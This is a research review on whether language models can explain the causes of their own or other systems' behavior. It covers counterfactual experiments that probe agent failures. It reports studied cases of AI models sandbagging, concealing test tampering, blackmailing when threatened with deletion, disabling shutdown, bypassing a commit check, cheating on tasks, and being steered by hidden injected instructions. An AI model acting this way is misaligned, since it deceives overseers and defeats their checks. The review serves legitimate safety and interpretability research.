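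Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of the point in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose two secret words both fit a game of hangman so far, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. A model that sees only the public conversation has the same input whichever word is supposed to be the secret, so it must give the same reply, or the same mixture of replies, in both cases. That can't be correct for both words. Many chat systems discard a model's private reasoning between turns, so a word the model picked there is gone by the next guess. Baldelli and colleagues found that models could play consistently when given private notes that carried over between turns.

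Language models sometimes settle on what to write before they write it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended requests such as "Think of a food", fifty times each. The version trained as an assistant kept returning to the same few topics, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before its first word. The model could also use this stored intention to judge whether it had written an answer. When the researchers replaced its internal record of the open request with the record of a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis, the model often claimed, wrongly, that someone else had written the start of its answer, apparently because the answer no longer matched the stored intention.

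This is compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, which rules out a choice that differs between identical runs but not a tendency they all share. An explanation of a shared tendency could be about something real, so an explainer has much more to get right if an agent skips its tests in nearly every run than if it does so occasionally.

### Explaining another system's bad decisions

In all these experiments, the model explained its own output. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studied models that explain a different system, which is closer to one instance reading another's transcript. The system was a statistical program that tracked electricity demand in Germany and raised or lowered generation. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or a Gemini model received the program's previous estimate of demand,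 the latest reading, the new estimate, a forecast and the action taken. The model then wrote one sentence explaining the action to a human operator.

For each model, the researchers selected 20 steps at which the program had acted wrongly, which they defined as moving generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand when its own planner rated a move the other way as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini in 19. The models described the actions as cautious about cost, smoothing out demand or following the forecast, and the figures they cited were correct.

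Part of this result comes from how the question was worded. The prompt asked why the program had chosen the action, presented the action as deliberate, and told the models to focus on practical implications and "not the math". Raval and colleagues acknowledge that this wording encourages a justification, though they consider it realistic. The models also saw neither the planner's ratings nor later demand, so a careful reader might have missed some of the errors too. The study graded whether an explanation defended the action, which isn't the same as whether it named the cause. For example, "It was following the forecast" could be a poor defense of a decision and still be part of the reason for it.

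Raval and colleagues describe two other kinds of failure. In the first case, they added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten consecutive steps, which pushed the program's estimate off by as much as 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from that period mentioned anything suspicious. However, the program's average error was already about 403 megawatts, and the researchers didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the change. In the second case, they hid instructions in a text field that accompanied the readings, and some of these instructions steered the explainers. Transcripts carry the same risk because they are full of text from web pages, files and other agents.

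The study proposes remedies for each problem but tests none of them:

- For unjustified actions, ask whether the action was justified instead of why the program chose it, have the explainer compare it with the next-best option, or look for disagreement between two models.
- For corrupted readings, supply an independent measurement or several earlier steps, and ask whether the new reading is consistent with them.
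- For hidden instructions, restrict what the text field can contain and keep it separate from the explainer's own instructions.

Asking whether an action was justified could create the opposite problem, in which the explainer finds fault with a harmless action. An explainer that readily defends bad actions might do this just as readily, and someone who asks why an agent failed has already said that it failed. Raval and colleagues recommend testing their remedies on correct actions too, to measure how often the explainer wrongly faults them.

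The rates in these studies probably won't carry over to current models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, Wu's fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer models that Cetoli and Shkolnikov tested are small. The tasks are also much smaller than an agent's run of a thousand actions. A longer transcript gives an explainer more evidence to check a theory against, but it contains more events that could be mistaken for the cause.

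## The case that a reader can work out causes from the transcript

A reader can make testable claims about a model without seeing inside it. For example, a reader who claims that Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of randomNum because of the parameter names is predicting that different names would fix the mistake. Whether that prediction is right doesn't depend on how the reader arrived at it. People who are optimistic about reading transcripts can therefore judge an explanation by whether it lets someone predict what the model would do under changed conditions, regardless of what the explainer has access to.

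### Explanations as predictions

Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. Roughly as defined in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person reads a model's input, its output and an explanation, then guesses what the model would output for a different input or decides that there is no way to tell. A good explanation lets the person make guesses about many other inputs, and those guesses match what the model does. "The model weighed all the relevant factors" fails because it supports no guesses, while "The model always picks the first option" supports many that may be wrong.

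New inputs used to test an explanation have to be close to the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes an example in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asking whether the pea weighs the same as a dollar bill is a poor test of that explanation, because the answer depends mostly on what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

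### How CHIVE finds causes by experiment

Most earlier tests planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, so the researchers knew in advance which cause to look for. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that starts from ordinary conversations and looks for behaviors whose causes nobody knows yet. It has four steps:

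1. Sample: the model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest involve tools or special instructions.
2. Screen: an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and rates how unexpected the behavior is. It keeps behaviors that score at least 3 out of 5 and occur in at least 30% of the answers. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that a single answer can settle, such as whether the answer gives the wrong range, and this question stays fixed from then on.
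3. Investigate: the investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and has another model apply the fixed question to each. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments, trying to rule out rival causes as well as to confirm its favorite, and then writes an explanation.
4. Verify: a judge model reads the experiments and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the explanation. Only investigations that average at least 8 go into the test data.

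An investigation costs one or two dollars in model fees. The investigation into randomNum shows how much the third step can add. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but still gave the wrong range.

| Change to the prompt | Answers giving the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
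| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

It would have been hard to guess from the code alone that changing either name nearly fixes the problem, or that an explicit comment barely helps.

The investigator's written explanation is less dependable than these measurements. The investigator rejects the idea that Gemma, trying to stay helpful, avoided mentioning a bug, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such explanations as ground truth and grade predictors only against the measured rates.

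The researchers turn experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They set cutoffs of 50 points for a true claim and 15 for a false one, and discard edits that fall between them, where chance variation could decide the label. So the claim about renaming the parameters to a and b is true, one about adding the comment would be false, and one about asking for bugs, which moved the rate by about 44 points, would be discarded. The false claims are fairly plausible, because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth testing.

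### How well a reader predicts the experiments

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript from Gemma-3-27B and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. It could not run anything or see Gemma's internal states. Over 1,294 claims, it correctly judged 73% of the true ones and 74% of the false ones. Guessing would get about half right.

Accuracy depends on the cutoff between "yes" and "no", so the researchers mainly report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Opus 4.8 scored 0.814, GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793. In a separate run on Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought visible, the score was 0.87, perhaps because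 the reasoning gave the reader more information.

A model from one company can read a transcript from another company's model and predict fairly well which changes would have mattered. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Opus found that "xqc" also appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. It leaned slightly toward predicting that changing this default would matter, though Gemma might have picked the name simply because it belongs to a famous streamer. When the investigator changed the default, the behavior disappeared.

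Opus missed other causes that were just as visible. Gemma had turned a tabloid headline about a *Gilligan's Island* star who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about secret donations to charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity, but Opus had given this only a 34% chance.

These scores also come from a set with roughly equal numbers of true and false claims. Someone investigating a long transcript will usually have many more false candidates than true ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate causes matter, and that the reader makes errors at the same rates as Opus did. It would pick about 7 of the 10, along with about 23 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its picks would be right. Reading would still cut the list from 100 to about 30, which would help anyone who can test those 30.

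### What reading the model's internal states added

Karvonen and colleagues expected that a predictor might do better if it could also look inside the model. They gave it up to five queries with one of three activation-reading tools. An activation oracle answers questions about internal states, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labeled features. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden behavior and an investigator tried to uncover it. Here none of them improved the AUROC of any predictor:

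| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that phrase at every point and didn't mention the surrounding code. Opus correctly concluded from this that Gemma was reciting a memorized association. But in the Twitch case, the descriptions were full of famous streamers, and Opus abandoned its correct answer.

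The main problem seems to be that the autoencoder's outputs rarely connect cause and effect. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but a reader could already see both in the transcript. The researchers found outputs explicitly stating that the feature caused the behavior for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by just 0.001.

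This result doesn't settle how useful the tools are elsewhere. Behaviors that researchers train into a model tend to show up as concepts with no source in the prompt, which makes them easy to spot. The causes in CHIVE are ordinary features of the prompt, because the researchers establish each cause by editing the prompt. This favors anyone who reads the text. A co-author commenting on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the work, expects the tools to be most useful where such edits are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from causing harm because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, and it is very hard to build a realistic-looking test that offers a chance to do serious harm. Still, Karvonen and colleagues think that for now any causal claim based on these tools should count only as "suggestive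 evidence".

### Judging a proposed cause and naming one

A predictor in this test only has to judge someone else's proposed cause, whereas an explainer has to come up with one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that coming up with causes is the easier part. They took four published cases in which researchers had found a cause using an activation-reading tool. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

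Neither model saw a transcript, so both relied on general knowledge, like the observers in the job-applicant study. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could name approximately the right cause of most odd behaviors within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the hard part is choosing among the guesses. When asked why an agent failed, an explainer usually makes that choice itself and gives only one guess.

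Another of their experiments suggests that explainers choose badly when the question is open. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The user added an opinion, such as being pretty sure that the poster was not at fault, and Qwen3-8B gave a verdict that agreed with it. The researchers had measured whether Qwen would have given the same verdict without the opinion. They then showed the transcripts to Opus 4.8 and asked about the opinion in two ways:

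| Question put to Opus 4.8 | Blamed the opinion when it mattered | Blamed the opinion when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Would removing the opinion change the answer? | 67% | 12% |
| Why did the model give this answer? | 100% | 100% |

Opus could partly tell the two kinds of case apart, but only when asked about a specific change. When asked to explain the verdict, it named the user's opinion every time. On multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, the open question also made Opus more likely to blame a hint that hadn't mattered (43% of cases, against 10% when asked about a specific change).

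An explanation that names the opinion can still be correct in these cases, because the opinion could have contributed even though Qwen would have reached the same verdict without it. But the explanation doesn't show whether removing the opinion would change anything, which someone trying to prevent a repeat needs to know. An investigator can learn more from the same reader by listing possible changes and asking about each one.

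### Training models to predict and to explain

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model saw its own transcript followed by a claim, and answered "Yes" or "No". Claude ran the smaller model's investigations, so that model might have been learning from a stronger one. The larger model investigated itself, which rules this out.

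Training improved both models substantially. On new claims, including some from a different source of conversations, their AUROC came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got by reading the same transcripts. They also improved on the planted hints, which were not part of their training. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in every case that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. Afterward it predicted this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it wasn't, which is better than Opus. The larger model still predicted a change too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. Training brought the models roughly up to the level of a good outside reader, and a separate test found no sign that they were using information an outsider would lack.

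Training the models to write explanations worked less well, although the explanations they were trained on came from the same investigations. The researchers asked each model why it had given its answer, and checked whether it mentioned the planted opinion or hint only when that had affected the answer. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%, but the smaller model's did not improve.

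Five other models also received the explanations and had to predict the effects of edits. The untrained models' explanations didn't improve predictions over reading the transcript alone. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations described specific effects confidently and were often wrong. A capable reader can therefore predict less accurately with a fluent explanation than with the transcript alone.

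### When explanations do help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches a more encouraging conclusion with a measure called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. A predictor model sees a question, another model's answer to it, and a slightly different question. It predicts the other model's answer to the new question, first without that model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

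NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and about 82.1% with them. The gain was 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, an NSG of about 35%, which means that errors fell by about 35%. An NSG of zero would mean that the explanations made no difference, and a negative one that they made predictions less accurate.

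The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, or whom a self-driving car should hit. Except in the car dilemmas, the paired questions were real records that differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped on average, with NSGs from 11% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Bigger models didn't consistently score higher, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports positive results, from a similar before-and-after test with human users as well as language models.

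Some explanations were badly misleading. Depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading about 6% to 15% of the explanations, with a range of 6% to 8% for most of the frontier models. These figures include any cases in which the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation. In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. After the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

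NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the car dilemmas, where several models' explanations made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on those dilemmas was −30%.

The type of question is probably one reason explanations helped here but not in CHIVE. Most questions here involved choosing between two answers based on about ten listed features, so an explanation that names the important features directly helps predict the next case. CHIVE collects mistakes and odd choices, which the model often hadn't noticed and may be poorly placed to explain. Another likely reason is that stronger predictors benefit less from explanations. The two strongest predictors here gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12, and CHIVE's strongest predictors were more capable still.

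Without explanations, the predictors predicted far too often that answers would change, and part of the gain also came from correcting this bias. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18%. An explanation might do that just by making the original answer seem well founded. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped nearly as much, which gives some support to the view that an outsider can explain a model's behavior.

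### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

A model can also explain a decision by saying what would have reversed it. If it has judged a patient with a blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease, it might say it would have predicted low risk at 110. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements are true in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, and found that models are bad at making accurate ones even in very simple cases.

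One of their tasks was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask a model about every one and work out exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its answer would be the opposite, and checked whether the altered case did change the answer and whether it differed from the original no more than necessary.

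The seven models could usually change the answer or keep the alteration small, but not both. With no further instructions, their altered cases changed the answer 97% of the time in the income task, but they generally altered far more than necessary. Across all three tasks, only 2.9% of the alterations were the smallest that would work. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This is correct but shows almost nothing about how much a house must change before o3 values it above $1.5 million. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. Their alterations then changed the answer 36% of the time in the income task, and 14.9% of the alterations across all tasks were the smallest that would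 work.

An explanation of an agent's failure can go wrong in the same two ways. "The agent would have kept the database if the instructions had forbidden deletion, the credentials had worked and someone had been watching" is probably true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. "The agent would have kept the database if the error message had been slightly clearer" is much more useful if true, but the models in this study were usually wrong about the effects of changes that small.

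Mayne and colleagues looked for the reason in 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning. The model compared possible alterations correctly, but its reasoning never covered how it would respond to them. It often wrote as if another model had made the prediction. Telling it to predict its own behavior step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer work is more favorable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are much better at altering an input so that their own answer changes (a correlation of 0.87 with model size). It also finds that the altered inputs stay close to the originals. Both results can hold, because staying close is a looser requirement than finding the smallest change that works.

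The difference from CHIVE is also partly due to the task. CHIVE's predictors judged edits that someone else had chosen and that had either a large effect or little effect. Mayne and colleagues asked for the exact point at which an answer changes, which is much harder. A reader might reliably recognize that the release deadline mattered to the coding agent in the invented example without knowing how distant the deadline would have to be before the agent ran its tests.

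### How far this carries over to real failures

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviors CHIVE finds are simple. Examples include coding mistakes and strange choices in short stories, but developers worry more about cases like a model writing code to fool the program that grades it. The prompts were at most 8,000 characters long and the answers at most a few hundred words, a tiny fraction of the length of a run with a thousand actions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also note that they have not yet applied NSG to questions about alignment.

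CHIVE also selects for causes that a reader has some chance of finding. It excludes claims with vague mechanisms, edits whose effects didn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. Scores were a few points lower when all of these were included. More capable models produced fewer behaviors with a concrete cause, so the easy cases may become rarer as models improve.

Uncommon failures are largely missing as well. An agent that skips its tests in three runs out of ten would barely pass the screening step. An edit that stopped the skipping completely would lower the rate by only 30 percentage points, too little for the claim to count as true. Many serious incidents are probably much rarer than three in ten runs.

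Finally, people investigating real failures often want to know what the model believed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a recent system card, a developer's published report on tests of a new model, which said that a model had viewed bypassing permissions as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. That is another prediction about changed conditions, but it is often hard to design an edit that changes only what a model believes about its permissions.

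## The case that an explanation is a hypothesis until an experiment tests it

An investigator who can rerun a failed agent can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the failure goes away, instead of judging the explanation by how convincing it sounds. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Why did my model do that?*, a set of investigations into models that deceived, cheated or deliberately did badly on tests. The method works the same way wherever a hypothesis came from, so an explanation from another instance of the model can be useful even if such explanations are often wrong.

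The motivating example is a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. The right response from the developer depends on whether this was deliberate misalignment or a mistake. A filter that blocks destructive actions until a person approves them would probably stop a confused agent, but an agent deliberately undermining oversight would look for a way around it.

### Reading first, then editing

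Singh and colleagues start by reading many runs, including the chain of thought, and listing every motive the text suggests. They accept that a chain of thought can be unfaithful, but this matters less at this stage because the list only has to include the right motive. Language models can help with the reading, but the researchers think people learn more from the runs themselves than from a model's summaries.

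They then look for an edit to the prompt or environment for which the candidate motives predict different behavior. Since nobody knows the true cause in these cases, they also want several methods to agree, preferably ones that would fail in different ways. They use "motive" to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across a range of situations, which a model can have without having anything like a human intention.

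### The email to investors

Their most detailed case concerns Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its task was to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. One of the company's files showed that its main client was a government agency using the product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email. In most of the others, it improved the email without mentioning the tracking. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, Kimi never added a warning.

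Kimi's chain of thought mentioned ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the fact that nobody was likely to check its work. The researchers edited the files and the prompt to test these and other possible motives:

| Edit | Runs in which Kimi warned the investors |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Have the product track vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Remove the sentence about an automated workflow with rarely reviewed logs | 51% |
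| State that investors face no financial harm | 54% |
| State that the company's operations are lawful | 56% |
| State that telling investors would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Combine several of these edits and remove a hint that the company had misled investors | 3% |

Removing the ethical problem had the largest effect of any single edit tested, but Kimi still warned the investors in about a third of runs. An explainer who said "it objected to the surveillance" would have named a real cause but left out several others.

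Disclosure also depended on the recipient. With the surveillance material unchanged, Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that Kimi was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information, because a model that simply wanted the abuse exposed would have told the reporter and the regulator more often. They also call ethical concern the largest single driver. However, changing the recipient from investors to landlords lowered disclosure by 54 points, while removing the ethical problem lowered it by 30, so which cause appears largest depends on which edits the investigator tries.

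Counting the motives Kimi cited would have produced a different ranking from the experiments. The researchers required Kimi to justify each change to the email, and had Gemini 3 Pro record which motives it mentioned. When Kimi warned the investors, it cited investor protection and legal compliance at least 96% of the time, and ethical concerns 84% of the time. Yet the edits addressing investors' losses and the law each lowered disclosure by only about 10 points. The number of mentions is a poor measure of a motive's weight, since Kimi could list as many motives as it liked. When the researchers gave it five motives to rank, it most often put human rights first, whether it was continuing its own run or reading the finished run as an outsider. That agrees with the experiments, but the researchers had already narrowed the choice to five.

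### How many runs a test needs

Models vary from run to run, so an edit can seem to work by luck. Suppose an investigator runs the agent n times with the original prompt and n times with the edited one, and the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂. The standard error, which measures how much the observed difference will typically vary by chance, is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs that difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

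n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The following sample sizes are illustrative and are not the ones Singh and colleagues used:

| True change in the failure rate | Runs needed for each version of the prompt |
|---|---|
| 65% to 35% | About 40 |
| 65% to 60% | About 1,470 |

With 30 runs of each version, a 30-point drop would be about 2.4 standard errors and would probably show up, but a 5-point drop would be about 0.4 standard errors and would be indistinguishable from noise. Detecting the 5-point drop as reliably would take roughly 37 times as many runs, so a small experiment that finds "no effect" has usually ruled out only a large one.

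Rare failures take many runs to study for the same reason. If an agent deletes a database in 1% of runs, an investigator needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

### A note from a previous instance

DeepSeek R1 took a simple math test and found a note among the files that appeared to come from a previous instance of R1, but which the researchers had written. According to the note, that instance had replaced the real questions with easy ones so that nobody could use the test to assess models for autonomous weapons, and had hidden this from the evaluators. When then asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

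R1's chain of thought often contained arguments such as "we must be consistent with the previous instance's actions," rather than the more obvious objection to weapons. The researchers therefore kept the weapons but attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer instead. If R1 had been concealing the tampering mainly because of the weapons, it should have continued. Instead, the concealment rate fell to 7.4%, about a sixth of the original rate. The same edit at most halved the rate in the other models they tested.

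They also checked two other, more mundane explanations. R1 might have found a note from itself more believable, but it expressed doubts about the note about as often in both versions (12.2% of runs with the previous instance and 16.6% with the developer). Or it might not have realized that the form's question covered the note, but when the note said that the previous instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed this in only one of 86 runs.

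Sentence-level resampling is another way to test a chain of thought. The investigator cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence and has the model continue from there many times, then does the same from just after the sentence. The difference in how often the behavior occurs between the two sets of continuations estimates the sentence's effect. Singh and colleagues did this with 50 continuations at each point in two of R1's runs. In one run, the sentence "However, the previous instance already did the tampering" raised the rate of concealment by about 21 percentage points.

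This result is weaker than it looks because the standard error can be as large as 10 points with 50 continuations on each side, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring sentences in each run, which favors sentences that scored high by chance. In a broader and more convincing test, whenever R1 wrote a sentence that relied on who had written the note, the researchers rejected it and had R1 write another. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. The remaining concealment might have had other causes, or the note's authorship might have influenced R1 without R1 writing about it.

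R1 had never tampered with anything, so it was being consistent with behavior that the researchers had made up. Concealment also dropped considerably when they removed the line "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note. So "R1 wants to be consistent with itself" is too broad an explanation, and a better one would include the appeal for understanding.

### Laziness or misunderstanding

*Model Incrimination* includes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, sometimes took a shortcut. It had to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a small file. The check blocked the commit because the library already contained many type errors, which are places where code may be handling the wrong kind of data. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought included complaints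 that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said to leave the errors alone when the researchers described the situation from the outside and asked what should be done, but it never did. They concluded that Kimi was inclined to take the option that took less effort.

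What Kimi K2 Thinking says about a run from the outside may not match how it saw the matter during the run. In a different experiment, it had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and it often cheated by reading the file that contained the number. When the researchers continued these runs and asked whether the solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they gave it the run to read as an outsider, it never said yes. Its view of the type errors during the run could have differed just as much from its outside answer. The smooth fall in shortcuts is better evidence, because it comes from what Kimi did.

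The researchers tested whether Kimi knew the user would disapprove of the shortcut by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would have missed the shortcut. Kimi chose the narrow review no more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly, so it showed no sign of a cover-up. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Kimi didn't know, because it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

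### Alarming behavior with ordinary causes

The same researchers have collected ten published cases of alarming behavior that turned out to have what they consider a benign explanation. In one, models working through math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced it to ambiguity about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority.

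Another case involved a model deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. R1 read a document saying that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would make it unlearn the skill instead of deploying it. It then underperformed in 60.5% of runs. In its chain of thought, R1 struggled to work out whether the user wanted it to do well or badly. Singh and colleagues made two sets of edits to clear this up, which together reduced sandbagging to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero. One set of edits left the threat in force but indicated that the user hadn't meant the model to see it, so a model trying to protect itself should have kept failing on purpose.

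A transcript would be most likely to mislead a reader about blackmail. Claude Opus 4.1 often blackmailed people in a scenario where it faced deletion. Its prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues used resampling to test the sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning, and found that they had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed someone. A reader who saw a threat of deletion, then thoughts about survival, then blackmail would naturally assume that each led to the next.

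Neither result completely rules out self-preservation. Opus 4.1 still blackmailed people in 18% of runs without the instruction. And a tendency to avoid deletion could affect a model's behavior without depending on any particular sentence, so removing the sentences might not remove it.

In other cases, the model had misread its situation. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results when testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. It had mistaken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and it had been trained to ignore such instructions. Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to write a prompt that would make another model better at math, and it often copied the test answers into the prompt. It stopped when it had to record after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggests poor judgment more than an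 intention to cheat.

### How edits can mislead

An edit may fail to change what the investigator wanted to change. In the sandbagging case, the researchers first added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of R1's "maximum mathematical capabilities", but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had noticed the sentence but was still confused, because it decided that the document's warning mattered more. Without reading that reasoning, someone might have concluded from the 34.9% figure that confusion explained less than half of the behavior.

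An edit may also change more than the factor it is meant to test. In the secret-number task, the researchers replaced a serious evaluation with a casual guessing game, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also made Kimi more likely to treat the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The seriousness of the evaluation may therefore have mattered more than the 20-point drop suggests.

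In both cases, the researchers found the problem by reading the chain of thought again after the edit. This makes the method somewhat circular, because the experiment is supposed to test what the model wrote about its reasons, yet the researchers rely mainly on that same writing to check the experiment. Making the same change in several ways helps, because the versions are unlikely to share every side effect.

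One cause can also hide the effect of another. Moving the company in the investor email from Myanmar to Sweden lowered Kimi's disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. After they removed the ethical and legal triggers, and a line suggesting that the company had misdescribed its client, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country made little difference while Kimi had stronger reasons to warn the investors. An investigator who made one edit at a time would have wrongly ruled out the country as a cause.

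Testing every combination of factors quickly becomes impractical. Six factors that can each be present or absent make 64 versions of the prompt. Running each version 40 times takes 2,560 runs, and would reliably reveal only large differences between any two versions.

Even a tested explanation may not hold in a similar situation. The researchers wrote another scenario, in which the surveillance helped a government relocate people to make way for infrastructure. There, a general assurance that everything was legal cut disclosure from 62% to 33%, a much larger effect than in the original case. An assurance citing specific laws cut it only to 46%. The researchers don't know why. They suggest measuring how well they understand a behavior by predicting its rate in conditions they haven't tried. They would have little confidence in such predictions for DeepSeek v3.2, one of the models that read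 the tampering note.

### When nobody can repeat the original run

Real incidents are harder to rerun than experiments. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites a study of agents that describes the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened. This randomness matters less for finding causes, because an investigator needs to know how often a failure occurs and doesn't have to reproduce the identical run. Missing files and live services that have changed since the incident are a bigger obstacle.

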